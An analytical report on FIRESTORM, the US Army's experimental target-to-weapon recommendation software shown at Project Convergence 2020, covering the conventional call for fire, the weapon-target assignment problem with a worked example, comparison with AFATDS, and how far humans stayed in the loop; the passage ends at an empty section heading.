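# FIRESTORM and the automated matching of targets to weapons in the US Army's Project Convergence

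## FIRESTORM, Project Convergence and the artillery request they were meant to speed up

FIRESTORM was experimental US Army software that took in reports of enemy targets and recommended which available weapon should strike each one. The name stands for FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations. "Fires" is the military term for artillery, missiles and other weapons that hit from a distance, and "multi-domain" means fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks together. The software drew wide attention in September 2020, when the Army showed it to reporters after a desert exercise called Project Convergence. Officials said the time from detecting a target to ordering fire had fallen from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds.

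The software came from the Armament Center, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey. Ketula Patel, chief of the center's Intelligence Systems branch, managed the program, according to *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021), published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. The software might have stayed in the laboratory without Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the team developing the Army's next combat vehicles. Coffman told visiting reporters that the New Jersey work had gone on for "a couple years" and that he first heard of it in July 2019. He said it "needed a little bit of work", according to C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence*, so his side gave it scientists and money.

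Coffman's team belonged to Army Futures Command, which was in charge of modernizing the Army and wanted it to hit targets faster. The command's leader, General John Murray, argued that taking tens of minutes to identify and hit a target had probably been acceptable in the Iraq wars but would not be on a future battlefield, which he expected to be more lethal and more dispersed. Lacdan (2020) reported his argument in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, written for the Army's news service the day after Murray announced the exercise.

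A second motive concerned procurement. The Army had cancelled Future Combat Systems, its earlier attempt at a fully networked force, in 2009. Murray and Hagner (2021), in *Project Convergence*, blame its planners for writing requirements around technologies that they only expected to mature on time. Under Project Convergence, the Army would instead try unfinished technology in the field first and write a requirement later if it worked, an approach that suited a half-built laboratory program well.

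### How a conventional call for fire works

Artillery crews usually cannot see their targets. Someone else has to find the target, someone has to check that the shot is safe, and someone has to convert the target's map location into gun settings. The standard request that starts this process is the call for fire, which Army doctrine covers in FM 3-09, the fire support field manual reissued in 2024, and TC 3-09.30, the training circular on observed fires.

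An artillery request begins with the observer, usually a soldier from a small fire support team that moves with an infantry or tank company. The observer finds the target, judges that it is hostile, fixes its position and decides what kind of fire to ask for. Honest MOS's *Call for fire*, an unofficial guide to the doctrine, divides the request into six set elements sent in three transmissions. The first gives the caller's identity and the type of mission, the second gives the target's location, and the third describes the target and specifies the ammunition wanted and when to fire. The people receiving the request read each transmission back before the observer sends the next. Observers can also send the request as a digital message to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the Army's established software for planning and directing artillery fire.

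The request then goes to the fire support officer, an artillery officer who works beside the commander of an infantry or armored unit and knows what that commander wants hit first. The officer decides whether the target is worth the ammunition and whether mortars, cannon or aircraft suit it best. In some arrangements, the observer calls the guns directly while the fire support officer, whose silence counts as consent, listens in.

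Then someone has to clear the shot. The staff of the commander responsible for the area around the target confirms that no friendly troops are close enough to be hurt and that the shot violates no boundaries or restrictions marked on the map. Because a shell fired at long range climbs thousands of meters, the staff who manage airspace also check for helicopters, drones or jets along its path. If they find one, either the aircraft moves or the guns wait. Both checks depend on people outside the artillery, who may be busy or out of radio contact.

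The fire direction center turns the request into orders. To assign the target to a firing unit, its battalion-level staff plot the target on the map and check it again for friendly units and fire restrictions, according to *NTC’s FDC Ways To Success* (Holiday, Sahi and colleagues, 2025). Holiday and colleagues, who coach artillery units at the Army's National Training Center, warn that units tend to stop updating the map once the fighting starts, which can produce wrong firing orders and friendly casualties. A smaller center with the guns then computes the direction, barrel elevation, propellant charge and fuze setting. The fire direction officer is responsible for the solution and for knowing whether each howitzer can reach the target and has the right shells.

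Finally, the gun crew's chief checks the settings, and the crew loads and fires the gun. The crew decides very little about the target, though a chief who sees something unsafe can stop the shot. The observer watches where the first rounds land and calls corrections if they miss.

Murray and Hagner say a traditional mission takes 10 to 20 minutes in total. They cite no timing study and do not divide the figure among the steps, so any account of how long each step takes is partly inference. The steps run largely one after another, and at each handover someone reads back, retypes or replots what the last person already knew. Clearance takes as long as the slowest reply. Even checking that two units would not fire at the same target took a phone call between operators in 2020, C4ISRNET reported. Preparation shortens the process considerably. Units rehearse against planned targets, with the real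 firing data if possible, so the slow missions are likely to be the ones nobody foresaw.

Some of the minutes an artillery request takes are spent relaying messages and could be cut without loss. In others, a person is checking whether the observer identified the target correctly or whether a friendly patrol has moved. The Army applied FIRESTORM to the middle of the chain, where the fire support officer and the battalion fire direction center choose a weapon and the airspace staff look for conflicts. Artillery instructors have long called the observer the eyes of the system and the fire direction center its brain. Marc Sanzari, a computer scientist at the Armaments Center, used the same comparison for FIRESTORM, telling a U.S. Army writer that it was "essentially the brains of the operation".

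### The 2020 exercise

Project Convergence is the Army's series of large experiments on linking sensors, command posts and weapons. It is the Army's part of a Defense Department plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons in one network. The first exercise took place at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert, where Coffman wanted the heat and dust to strain the equipment.

Published accounts disagree about when the exercise ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence* (2022) dates it from 11 August to 1 September. The Army's end date is 18 September. *Campaign of learning* (Reinier, 2020) gave that date while the exercise was still under way, and *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020) repeated it a week after the exercise closed. The later date is right, and 1 September looks like a slip, because Army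 photographs show a drone back from functional testing at Yuma on 15 September and soldiers starting weapons tests there on 17 September.

The demonstrations of 21 and 23 September came after those five weeks. Reinier calls them "distinguished visitor days", and they were partly meant to unify the Army's senior leaders behind the project. Most of what the public knows about FIRESTORM in 2020 comes from those two days and from interviews with the officials who ran the event. Visitors saw the polished result of weeks of testing and repair, during which engineers rewrote code every night.

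Sources also differ on the number of participants. *Project Convergence 2020* (Roque, 2020) cites an Army spokeswoman as saying that more than 500 people would take part, and the Congressional Research Service also gives about 500. Lacdan reports more than 800 soldiers and civilians. The sources may have differed in whom they counted as participants.

The scenario was a war in 2035. Army planners divide such a war into five phases, from competition short of fighting through to its aftermath, and the live events at Yuma followed the three in the middle:

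- **Penetrate:** satellites in low orbit found the weapons with which an enemy would keep US forces at a distance, and long-range artillery fired on them.
- **Dis-integrate:** aircraft took apart what remained of the enemy's long-range defenses.
- **Exploit:** ground forces attacked with targeting data from all the sensors.

The demonstrations were deliberately small, using two sensors, two shooters and two targets at a time to show single "threads" through what the Army hoped would become a large web. There are only two ways to assign two weapons to two targets, one each, so the demonstrations could show that the connections worked but could hardly test how well software chooses among many options.

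The opening demonstration on 23 September, as C4ISRNET described it, used nearly all the systems that recur in accounts of FIRESTORM. Satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a stand-in for TITAN, a ground station then in development for receiving and processing data from many sensors. The stand-in was at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles from Yuma. There Prometheus, an artificial intelligence program, combined the data and picked out likely targets. An Army official acknowledged that its accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to check its findings. The targets then appeared in the Tactical Assault Kit, digital map software that shows friendly and enemy positions. Operators also saw FIRESTORM's recommendations there. The weapon was the Extended Range Cannon Artillery, a prototype self-propelled howitzer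 with a 30-foot barrel, which fired at a target 40 kilometers away. FIRESTORM could also pass targets to AFATDS, so it added to the existing artillery software rather than replacing it.

Some shots missed, Lacdan reported, and Coffman said that the network built for the event would not be "sufficient to scale". AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army’s Future* reports that officials also called automatic target recognition for air defense "brittle". But the teams used satellites more than 350 times in six weeks, and a Marine Corps F-35 fighter that at first could not communicate with the troops on the ground was exchanging targets with them by the end.

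### In the loop and on the loop

Arguments about this kind of software center on whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The difference matters when the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a dead radio, because only the second system will then fire. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has an automatic mode of the second kind, in which it can track and shoot at an incoming missile while a sailor supervises, because there may be no time to ask for approval.

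The old call for fire is mostly an in-the-loop procedure, because several people must each act before a shell is fired. But it has always had a small on-the-loop element. A fire support officer who listens to the radio net and consents by silence is on the loop in the strict sense, though other people in the chain must still say yes.

Army officials firmly described FIRESTORM as a system with a person in the loop. When a reporter suggested that the software might one day fire weapons by remote control, Coffman said this was "nowhere on the scope", according to Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020). Murray and Hagner said it was Army policy that a person always makes the decision. They also thought the debate over "in the loop" and "on the loop" could wait until the Army had proved it could build the loop at all. Neither phrase specifies how long the person has to decide or how much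 they can see before approving, so a system can count as "in the loop" whether the person has a great deal of time and information or almost none.

### How finished the software was

In 2020 FIRESTORM was a prototype, not a program of record, the Army's term for a development or purchase with its own approved requirement and budget line. It therefore had no official requirement yet against which it could be formally tested. Officials said it still needed hardening for field use. In 2021 it remained in what the Army calls the science and technology phase. Patel told AFCEA that the decision-aiding part ran mainly on Linux laptops and that the Android version for handheld devices lagged behind.

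The Army's main claim about its progress uses the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised and the Defense Department adopted. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 3, experiments have shown that the critical idea works, typically piece by piece in a laboratory. At level 4, developers test the components together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they do so in more realistic surroundings. Level 6 requires a demonstration of a working model or prototype of the system in a "relevant environment", one that reproduces the important conditions of real use. Level 7 requires a demonstration of the prototype in an operational setting, and a system reaches level 9 only after it has succeeded on actual missions.

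Murray and Hagner write that FIRESTORM rose from level 3 to level 6 because of the conditions at Yuma. A three-level rise in one summer is large but believable, because the programmers sat beside the people building the sensors and could fix a broken connection overnight. The two officers say this work would otherwise have taken months of correspondence between laboratories. However, the rating comes from the command that paid for the work, and they name no outside assessor. The scale also measures only maturity, so a prototype that runs in the right surroundings can reach level 6 even if it often recommends the wrong howitzer.

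FIRESTORM's intended users had also had little to do with it. Ahead of the 2021 exercise, AFCEA reported that soldiers would use the system "for the first time". This suggests that most of the operators who clicked through its recommendations in front of visitors in 2020 were not the people who would have to rely on them in a war.

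## How FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons

At the demonstration on 21 September 2020, a satellite in low orbit detected a mock-up of an enemy air-defense weapon on the Yuma range. FIRESTORM ranked it as a target to destroy and recommended a self-propelled howitzer, Stars and Stripes (2020) reported. A commander agreed, and the crew fired. Several other programs also handled information about the target, and press accounts do not always distinguish FIRESTORM's work from theirs.

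### From sensor report to firing message

The accounts conflict first over what identified the target. Stars and Stripes wrote that FIRESTORM determined that the object was an air-defense weapon, and that it learned to recognize enemy equipment through repeated exposure. C4ISRNET, describing a very similar engagement two days later, credited the identification to Prometheus, the program at the ground station in Washington State. C4ISRNET is probably right. Aided target recognition software, which detects and labels possible targets in sensor data for a person to check, learns from repeated exposure. Coffman said the exercise used such software too, and a visitor could easily have confused it with FIRESTORM. The distinction matters because choosing the best howitzer doesn't help if the software has mistaken a civilian truck for a launcher.

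FIRESTORM began its work once a target with a label and a location entered the Tactical Assault Kit. C4ISRNET reported that the software then processed the terrain, the available weapons, proximity, the number of other threats "and more". The terrain data came from One World Terrain, a three-dimensional digital map that the Army developed for training simulators, according to AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021). The same map showed the positions of friendly forces and updated automatically in command posts, in vehicles and on soldiers' handheld devices.

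The officials at Yuma did not explain how each input affected the result. FIRESTORM probably used distance to rule out weapons that could not reach the target. Terrain probably mattered because a hill can shield a target from a machine gun, while a howitzer can fire over it. The number of other threats probably mattered because a howitzer busy with one target is unavailable for the next.

Fox News (2020) gave a longer list that added weather, video and radio data links, and wrote that FIRESTORM compared all of this with a "seemingly limitless database". Weather is a plausible input because wind moves shells, but the database claim is harder to believe, since the decision-aiding part of the program ran mainly on laptops and the article cites no official for the claim. None of these lists includes hospitals or other protected sites, or the recognition software's confidence in its label.

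Coffman told Breaking Defense that FIRESTORM ranked the targets on the map by priority and calculated which units were best equipped and positioned to engage them. The weapons at Yuma included long-range artillery, missiles fired from a drone, mortars and machine guns. Coffman did not say what determined the ranking. Artillery staffs normally rank targets using a high-payoff target list, which names the targets whose loss would most help the commander's plan, and FIRESTORM presumably had an equivalent.

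The software also checked that two weapons were not about to fire needlessly at the same target, which operators otherwise had to settle by phone. In principle, the software only has to search a shared list of all missions for one already open against that target. This is harder when a drone and a satellite report the same launcher at slightly different positions, because the software must work out whether there is one launcher or two. A mistake could waste a second shot or leave a real launcher untargeted. A shared list therefore cannot guarantee that FIRESTORM "eliminates any potential misunderstandings" between operators, as C4ISRNET wrote.

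There is less evidence that FIRESTORM checked airspace in 2020. Coffman told Stars and Stripes that the common picture helped soldiers avoid collisions in the air. A map of helicopter positions lets a person notice a conflict, but computing a shell's path and comparing it with every aircraft's route is a much bigger task, and no account from Yuma describes FIRESTORM doing it. In 2021 AFCEA listed predicting air clearance and keeping airspace users apart among the capabilities that commanders' feedback would help refine, so some early version probably existed by then.

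Before acting on a recommendation, operators could open images or live video of the target in the Tactical Assault Kit. They then sent the order with a few clicks. The accounts describe one recommended weapon for each target and don't mention ranked alternatives or a stated reason for the choice, either of which would have helped an operator question it.

FIRESTORM then sent the pairing as a message to other software. For artillery, the message went to AFATDS, and gunners who would never see the target acted on it. For a gun on a vehicle, it went to a remote weapon station, which lets a gunner inside the vehicle aim and fire a roof-mounted weapon with a screen and a joystick. Motors already turn such a gun, so FIRESTORM's signal could point it at the target, which the Army calls slew to cue. The gunner still had to look through the sights and pull the trigger. At Yuma, Humvees and armored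 trucks carried these stations as stand-ins for vehicles that Coffman's team was still developing.

A year later, Patel described a smaller role for the software in close combat. She told AFCEA that tank commanders would continue to engage targets as they saw fit in direct fire, meaning shots at targets the crew can see, without FIRESTORM's involvement. When a platoon had more targets than it could handle, the software would pass the surplus to weapons outside the platoon. It could also warn a crew about a target beyond its line of sight.

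### A decision tree with one node

Patel's interviews with AFCEA are the fullest public account of how FIRESTORM chose a weapon. She described a decision tree with "many, many factors". A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the last answer gives a result. In an invented example for artillery, the questions might be whether the target is within 30 kilometers, then whether it is moving, then whether it has armor, and the result might be "howitzer" or "drone missile". A small tree is useful to military users because they can trace a result they doubt back to the answer that produced it.

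In 2020 FIRESTORM had only one "decision node", and Patel's team planned many more for 2021. It is unclear what she meant by a node. AFCEA's writer took the extra nodes to mean that the software would use more factors. But a node in a decision tree is normally a single question, so a tree with one node would cover only one question, such as which available weapon is closest. That doesn't fit well with the list of inputs that reporters heard at Yuma. Patel may have meant a single point at which the software made a recommendation based on several factors. Or she may have meant a single station in the network that ran the decision software, since she also spoke of "decision-aid nodes" and of working at different levels of command. Coffman called FIRESTORM a "computer brain", but on any of these readings the 2020 version was a modest program.

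No specification, code or test data for FIRESTORM appears to have been published. Patel did not say whether engineers wrote the tree's rules by hand or derived them from data. Neither she nor the officials at Yuma explained where the target priorities came from, which estimates of weapon effectiveness the software used or how it handled doubtful identifications. They also did not say whether FIRESTORM considered each target separately or compared all the targets with all the weapons at once. This can greatly affect the quality of the pairings, and a standard problem in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, can be used to work out how much.

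### The weapon–target assignment problem

The weapon–target assignment problem, which mathematicians have worked on since the 1950s, is how to distribute a limited number of weapons over a set of targets so that as little enemy value as possible survives. No source says that FIRESTORM solved this problem, but the problem defines exactly what "the best shooter" would mean when there are several targets.

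Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the textbook version, in which weapons come in types and a planner chooses how many of each type to fire at each target. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, treat each weapon individually, which is simpler to follow. The task is then to choose the assignments that minimize

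Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

with each weapon going to at most one target. The symbols have these meanings:

- j numbers the targets, and i numbers the weapons.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number for how much the commander wants it destroyed.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j if it fires at it, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives the shot.
- xᵢⱼ is the decision itself. It equals 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it does not. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so a weapon sent elsewhere leaves target j's chances unchanged.
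- Πᵢ means "multiply over all the weapons", which gives the probability that target j survives everything fired at it.
- Σⱼ means "add over all the targets", which gives the total value expected to survive.

The multiplication assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently. If two howitzers aim at the same wrong coordinates, both will miss, and the formula will overstate the benefit of the second. The formula also has no term for hitting the wrong thing.

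Large cases are hard to solve exactly for two reasons. First, the number of possible assignments grows very quickly. Two weapons and two targets allow nine assignments, counting those that leave a weapon unused, while 20 of each allow about 3 × 10²⁶. Clever methods can discard most of these without examining them. The greater difficulty is that a weapon's value depends on where the others go. A second missile adds little if the first has probably destroyed the target, so a planner cannot score every weapon against every target once and then add up the scores.

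This dependence disappears if each target must receive exactly one weapon. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, shows that the product then becomes a sum, which makes the problem linear and much easier to solve. FIRESTORM's check against duplicate fire may have had a similar effect. If it never allowed a second weapon on the same target, the problem was close to the linear one, but the software could not deliberately assign two weapons to an important target. C4ISRNET wrote only that the check prevented "redundant" fire, so it may have allowed two weapons where one was unlikely to be enough.

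The general problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that nobody has found a method that stays fast on every large case. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases of up to 80 of each exactly, and got very close to the best answer for 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, reported handling 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. They also solved exactly, in seconds, problems that had previously taken hours. NP-completeness describes the worst cases, which an ordinary battlefield need not produce. The demonstrations at Yuma were small enough that computing power probably did not limit them.

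### Two weapons and two targets

Even with only two weapons and two targets, an obvious rule can fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that target 1 is an air-defense launcher worth 10 and target 2 is a moving tank worth 6. Weapon A is a guided missile with a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.7 chance of destroying the tank. Weapon B is a howitzer with a 0.7 chance against the launcher, which is stationary, but only a 0.2 chance against the tank.

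The obvious rule, giving the best weapon to the most important target, does not always destroy the most value. Under that rule, the missile goes to the launcher and destroys an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The howitzer goes to the tank and adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, for a total of 9.2. Swapping the two weapons raises the total, because it loses a little on the launcher and gains much more on the tank.

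| Assignment | From the launcher | From the tank | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile on launcher, howitzer on tank | 8.0 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Howitzer on launcher, missile on tank | 7.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Both on launcher | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Both on tank | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The best choice is to fire the missile at the tank and the howitzer at the launcher, because the howitzer is nearly as good as the missile against the launcher but almost useless against the tank. A program that handled each target separately would miss this pairing. It would choose the missile for both targets and, having only one, probably assign it to the more important target. It would also miss the pairing if the launcher appeared first and the missile was already in the air when the tank arrived.

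Maximum marginal return, a common shortcut for large cases described by Mammadov and colleagues, also goes wrong here. It repeatedly makes whichever assignment adds the most at that moment. It would first send the missile to the launcher for a gain of 8. The howitzer would then add 1.4 against the launcher or 1.2 against the tank, so it would go to the launcher too. The total is 9.4, 16 percent below the best available. Such shortcuts often do well on large problems, but they aren't guaranteed to on any particular one.

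At Yuma, Coffman told Stars and Stripes that the technology was "allowing our most effective killers to go after the highest priority target", which sounds like the obvious rule. If FIRESTORM had worked exactly like that, it would have scored 9.2 in this example. It would be unfair to treat his remark as a specification, but nothing Patel or the Army said publicly rules out that FIRESTORM worked this way.

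The best assignment in the example also depends on the target values. If each target gets one weapon, the swap is better only if the tank is worth more than 2. At exactly 2, both arrangements destroy an expected value of 8.4, and below that the missile should go to the launcher. If both weapons may fire at the same target, as the textbook formula permits, the swap is best only if the tank is worth more than about 3.4. Below that, the best plan is to fire both weapons at the launcher and leave the tank alone.

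The tank's value of 6 is a judgment that firing trials can't verify, though they can test the missile's 0.8 chance against a launcher. A commander who needs to clear a path for aircraft might value the tank at 1, while one whose infantry is about to meet it might value it at 12. The same arithmetic then assigns the weapons to different targets. Whoever sets the values therefore largely determines the pairing, even if someone else approves it on the screen.

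Doubt about identification has a similar effect. If there is only an even chance that target 2 is a tank, its expected value drops from 6 to 3, and the best plan changes from the swap to assigning both weapons to the launcher. A pairing program cannot make that adjustment if it receives only a label, without the recognition software's level of confidence.

Commanders can also set conditions that take priority over the total. Norkin includes a version in which a particular target must be hit with at least a given probability. If the commander requires a 90 percent chance of destroying the launcher, both weapons must be fired at it, which gives a 94 percent chance. Mammadov and colleagues subtract the value of the weapons used but nothing for uncertainty. In the example, firing the missile as well as the howitzer at the launcher adds 4.2, so the missile should not be fired if the commander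 values keeping it at more than that. Coffman hoped that FIRESTORM would save ammunition by choosing weapons likely to destroy a target in few shots, so his team had some trade-off of this kind in mind.

### What AFATDS already did

Recommending weapons by computer was an old idea by 2020. In the 1980s Army planners wanted AFATDS to rank every target in the system and determine which available weapons could best defeat each one. ALSA (1995), a military office that publishes procedures shared by the services, described a typical case. An intelligence system or a radar aircraft sends AFATDS a digital report of an enemy surface-to-surface missile. AFATDS automatically checks the high-payoff target list and pairs the target with a weapon, and it warns the operator if the attack would break a restriction on fire.

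The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reference page *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* describes the same matching. As a fire mission moves through the chain, AFATDS compares the criteria for attack with the most effective weapons available at the lowest level of command. AFATDS coordinates weapons and support including artillery, mortars, naval guns, attack helicopters and aircraft, according to an Army weapons handbook that FAS hosts.

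According to the handbook, AFATDS also applies the commander's detailed guidance to each new target automatically. Before a battle, the staff prepare an attack guidance matrix, a table that sets out which kinds of targets to attack, when, by what means and with what effect, and the commander approves it. The staff also set standards for how accurate and how recent a target's location must be before anyone fires on it. The commander has therefore supplied the values and conditions of the assignment problem in advance.

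Less of FIRESTORM was new than the praise at Yuma suggested, because AFATDS could already receive a digital target report, look up the target's priority, recommend a weapon and flag a forbidden shot. FIRESTORM added the guns on individual vehicles to the same pool as the artillery and used a detailed terrain map. It also showed its recommendations to many more people, on a map that included targets recognition software had entered directly. These were mostly improvements in what the software was connected to. FIRESTORM may also have chosen weapons better than AFATDS did, but there isn't enough public evidence to compare them.

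If AFATDS gave the Army automatic pairing in the 1990s and a traditional mission could still take 10 to 20 minutes in 2020, most of the delay probably came from the reports, checks and handovers around the choice of weapon, rather than the choice itself. This is uncertain, because units may have made little use of AFATDS's automatic functions, and official descriptions of the system are no more independent than those of FIRESTORM.

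The most important difference between AFATDS and FIRESTORM for human control may be where their priorities came from. An officer who disagrees with an AFATDS recommendation can look for its source in guidance that a commander approved. If FIRESTORM used the same guidance, commanders kept about the same influence over pairing as before. But engineers at Picatinny gained some of that influence if they wrote the priorities into the decision tree themselves, and an operator at Yuma could not easily have noticed. Patel said in 2021 that her team was still working out what commanders would want to see, which suggests that the arrangement was unsettled.

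Graham (2023), in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, reported that the Army planned to use both FIRESTORM and AFATDS. FIRESTORM would pair sensors in the close fight with direct and indirect weapons at brigade level and below, and new versions of AFATDS would help pair longer-range weapons above that level. Coffman had placed FIRESTORM at division level and below in 2020, and Patel had spoken of serving everyone from a tank commander to a joint task force.

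### Whether the pairings were better

Patel considered better pairing a benefit separate from speed. She told AFCEA that her team was looking for "the best shooter and the best effects for any target", not just any available weapon. But she acknowledged in 2021 that "right now, we don't have quantified data" on the gain. Her team planned to run simulations with large numbers of targets in fiscal year 2022, record which weapons the software selected and develop a "cost metric" to score the results. The metric would measure how good the allocation was, and she specified that "cost" did not mean money.

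A metric of that kind could resemble the surviving value in the assignment problem. To show that FIRESTORM had improved anything, the Army would also need to use it to score the choices that AFATDS or experienced fire support officers made with the same targets and weapons. Someone outside the program would have to set the target values, because software tends to score well against priorities that its own designers chose. No results from the planned simulations appear to have been published.

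## The Army's view that the software recommended and people decided

Brigadier General Coffman, who ran the 2020 exercise, told reporters that the technology to take people out of the process already existed but that the Army would not use it for life-or-death decisions, C4ISRNET reported. The Army's case therefore depends on what it chose to leave to people, and its officials described three points at which a person had to act.

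Coffman told Breaking Defense that "a human must confirm that those are enemy or a threat" before any artillery mission or direct attack. After the software picked a weapon, a person also had to confirm its release, according to AFCEA's report of the officials' briefing on 23 September. FIRESTORM could turn a vehicle's remotely operated gun toward a target (slew to cue), but Coffman said that "the human has to pull the trigger", judging by what he sees in his sights.

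The Army's argument is stronger than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The two confirmations cover different mistakes, since a person can reject either the label on a target or the weapon chosen for it. The gunner also sees the target separately through the sights, which could expose a mistake in the image that the recognition software labeled. At each point, no weapon fires unless the person acts.

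General Murray's promise was looser than Coffman's version. According to Stars and Stripes, he said, "There will always be, when you have a lethal decision, a human involved." Someone who only typed in coordinates would count as "involved", so Coffman's version is the one worth testing.

### What the software was meant to free people for

Army officials also argued that automation would improve the decisions people made. Willie Nelson, the civilian who led Army Futures Command's work on satellites, described how much staff work the older method required before a decision. One analyst studied the photographs, another the radio signals and a third the radar images. Specialists then combined the results into a list of targets, and others compared that list with the commander's priorities and the available weapons. Nelson wanted software to replace these analysts and planners but not the people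 who decided, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* (2020). Murray made the same point at Yuma when he spoke of letting people and machines each do what they do best.

Better pairing can avoid wasted and duplicate shots, which saves ammunition and can protect the gun crew, because enemy radar can trace a shell back to the gun. Coffman said that front-line soldiers could also stay hidden while something else fired for them. A supporter of the software could add that every unnecessary shell is another chance to hit the wrong people.

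The claim about attention is plausible but depends on how the Army uses the time it saves. A fire support officer who no longer has to phone another unit about duplicate fire could spend those minutes studying video of the target. But Project Convergence was meant to shorten the mission, and if the saved minutes go toward firing sooner, the officer has no extra time to study the target.

Some people in the 2020 chain were also still doing clerical work. The terminal that relayed satellite data used eight-digit map coordinates, while AFATDS, the Army's artillery software, used ten. An operator who decided nothing about the target therefore had to "add a zero" by hand, according to a soldier quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data ‘From Space To Mud’*. Eight digits locate something to within 10 meters and ten digits to within one, so the change made a location look more precise without making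 it more accurate.

### The satellite shot at 40 kilometers

In the best-documented engagement, on 23 September, satellite images led to a howitzer shot at 40 kilometers. C4ISRNET's *US Army uses satellites to affect the state of the battlefield* (2020) lists seven steps for such engagements and mentions a person only in the last, where the person approves FIRESTORM's recommendation before the targeting data goes to the weapon. Nelson said his team and its partners ran this sequence about 350 times in six weeks.

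C4ISRNET calls its list simplified, so it may leave people out. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* mentions an operator at the ground station in Washington State who sent the target data to Yuma. That operator could have caught a mistake before FIRESTORM received the target, but the article doesn't say whether the job included checking the images or only passing on the message.

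Accounts also differ on which program chose the howitzer. C4ISRNET credits FIRESTORM. The Congressional Research Service wrote only that staff at Joint Base Lewis-McChord processed the target and passed the data back to Yuma "to a system to engage". Suits (2020) reported in *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities* that Nelson said Prometheus and the stand-in ground station could pass target information to the howitzer. An Army spokeswoman had given Janes, a defense publication, a similar description of the plan, and neither account mentions FIRESTORM.

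The Army had a second program, SHOT, that could also have matched targets to weapons. It used range, location, the type of target, weapon performance and priorities that people had set. It sent its plan to AFATDS, where commanders could decide whether to carry it out. Nelson told C4ISRNET after the exercise that FIRESTORM was effective for short-range weapons and that SHOT would do the same job for long-range ones. The Army had not decided whether it needed both. Coffman similarly distinguished FIRESTORM, which served a division and below, from the artificial intelligence hub at Lewis-McChord, which was testing how to coordinate fire across a whole theater of war.

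FIRESTORM probably recommended the howitzer on 23 September. C4ISRNET names it as the software used for that shot, and Stars and Stripes names it for a very similar one two days earlier. Army Times' *Inside Project Convergence* (2020) reports that, before the demonstrations, Murray outlined a plan for the ground station to send targeting information to a fire control element at Yuma. This suggests that Lewis-McChord's role was to supply targets and Yuma's was to choose weapons. Nelson's office ran the satellite side, which may be why some accounts leave out FIRESTORM. SHOT could still have chosen the weapon in some of the other 350 runs.

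The shot supports the Army's claim that a person approved each attack, but it is weak evidence that anyone compared one weapon with another. Mortars and machine guns could not reach 40 kilometers, so the only options may have been the howitzer and an armed drone.

### The helicopter shot at 56 kilometers

The second engagement began with a scout helicopter, which stood in for an aircraft the Army had not yet built. It carried small drones that it could launch in flight, and these formed a network to relay data back. According to Aviation Week, the helicopter was looking for the enemy's remaining defenses. FIRESTORM used the helicopter's data to map the battlefield and recommend a weapon, and the prototype howitzer hit a rocket launcher about 56 kilometers away.

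According to Fox News, operators at Lewis-McChord first used satellite connections to find the launcher and alerted the helicopters. One helicopter then used a small drone to locate the launcher before the howitzer received the coordinates. If this is right, people in at least two places had a chance to notice a mistake before anyone approved the shot. Aviation Week mentions only the helicopter and its drones, and it is unclear which account is more complete.

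Major General John George, who commanded the Army's research laboratories, told Fox News that FIRESTORM "makes the determination of which weapon is the safest and best" and that the human operator then says which weapon fires.

Fox News also reported that coordinates no longer had to pass through slow procedures at higher headquarters. Those procedures had also given another officer a chance to object. The Army based its case on the approvals that remained and left out any reviews that the new process removed. Airspace clearance may have been one of them. Officials told AFCEA that they had programmed FIRESTORM to choose weapons that would not interfere with the airspace, but they did not explain how it checked a shell's path or whether airspace staff still had to agree.

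Reporters could not easily have verified the approvals. Roque, who watched the demonstration on 23 September, writes in *Lessons learned* that the rapid chain of events was hard to follow at times and describes seeing several misfires. Visitors could watch a gun fire on a video screen but probably could not see who had clicked on what beforehand, so most of what they wrote about approvals must have come from officials.

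For the same reason, an article's failure to mention approval is weak evidence that nobody gave it. Aviation Week describes an autonomously flying Gray Eagle drone that hit an enemy command vehicle with a missile, and does not mention anyone authorizing the strike. C4ISRNET reported that the Army kept a human in the loop in all the engagements that used artificial intelligence. Someone probably did approve the drone's attack, but the evidence for that is the Army's general assurance.

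### Mortars, vehicle guns and slew to cue

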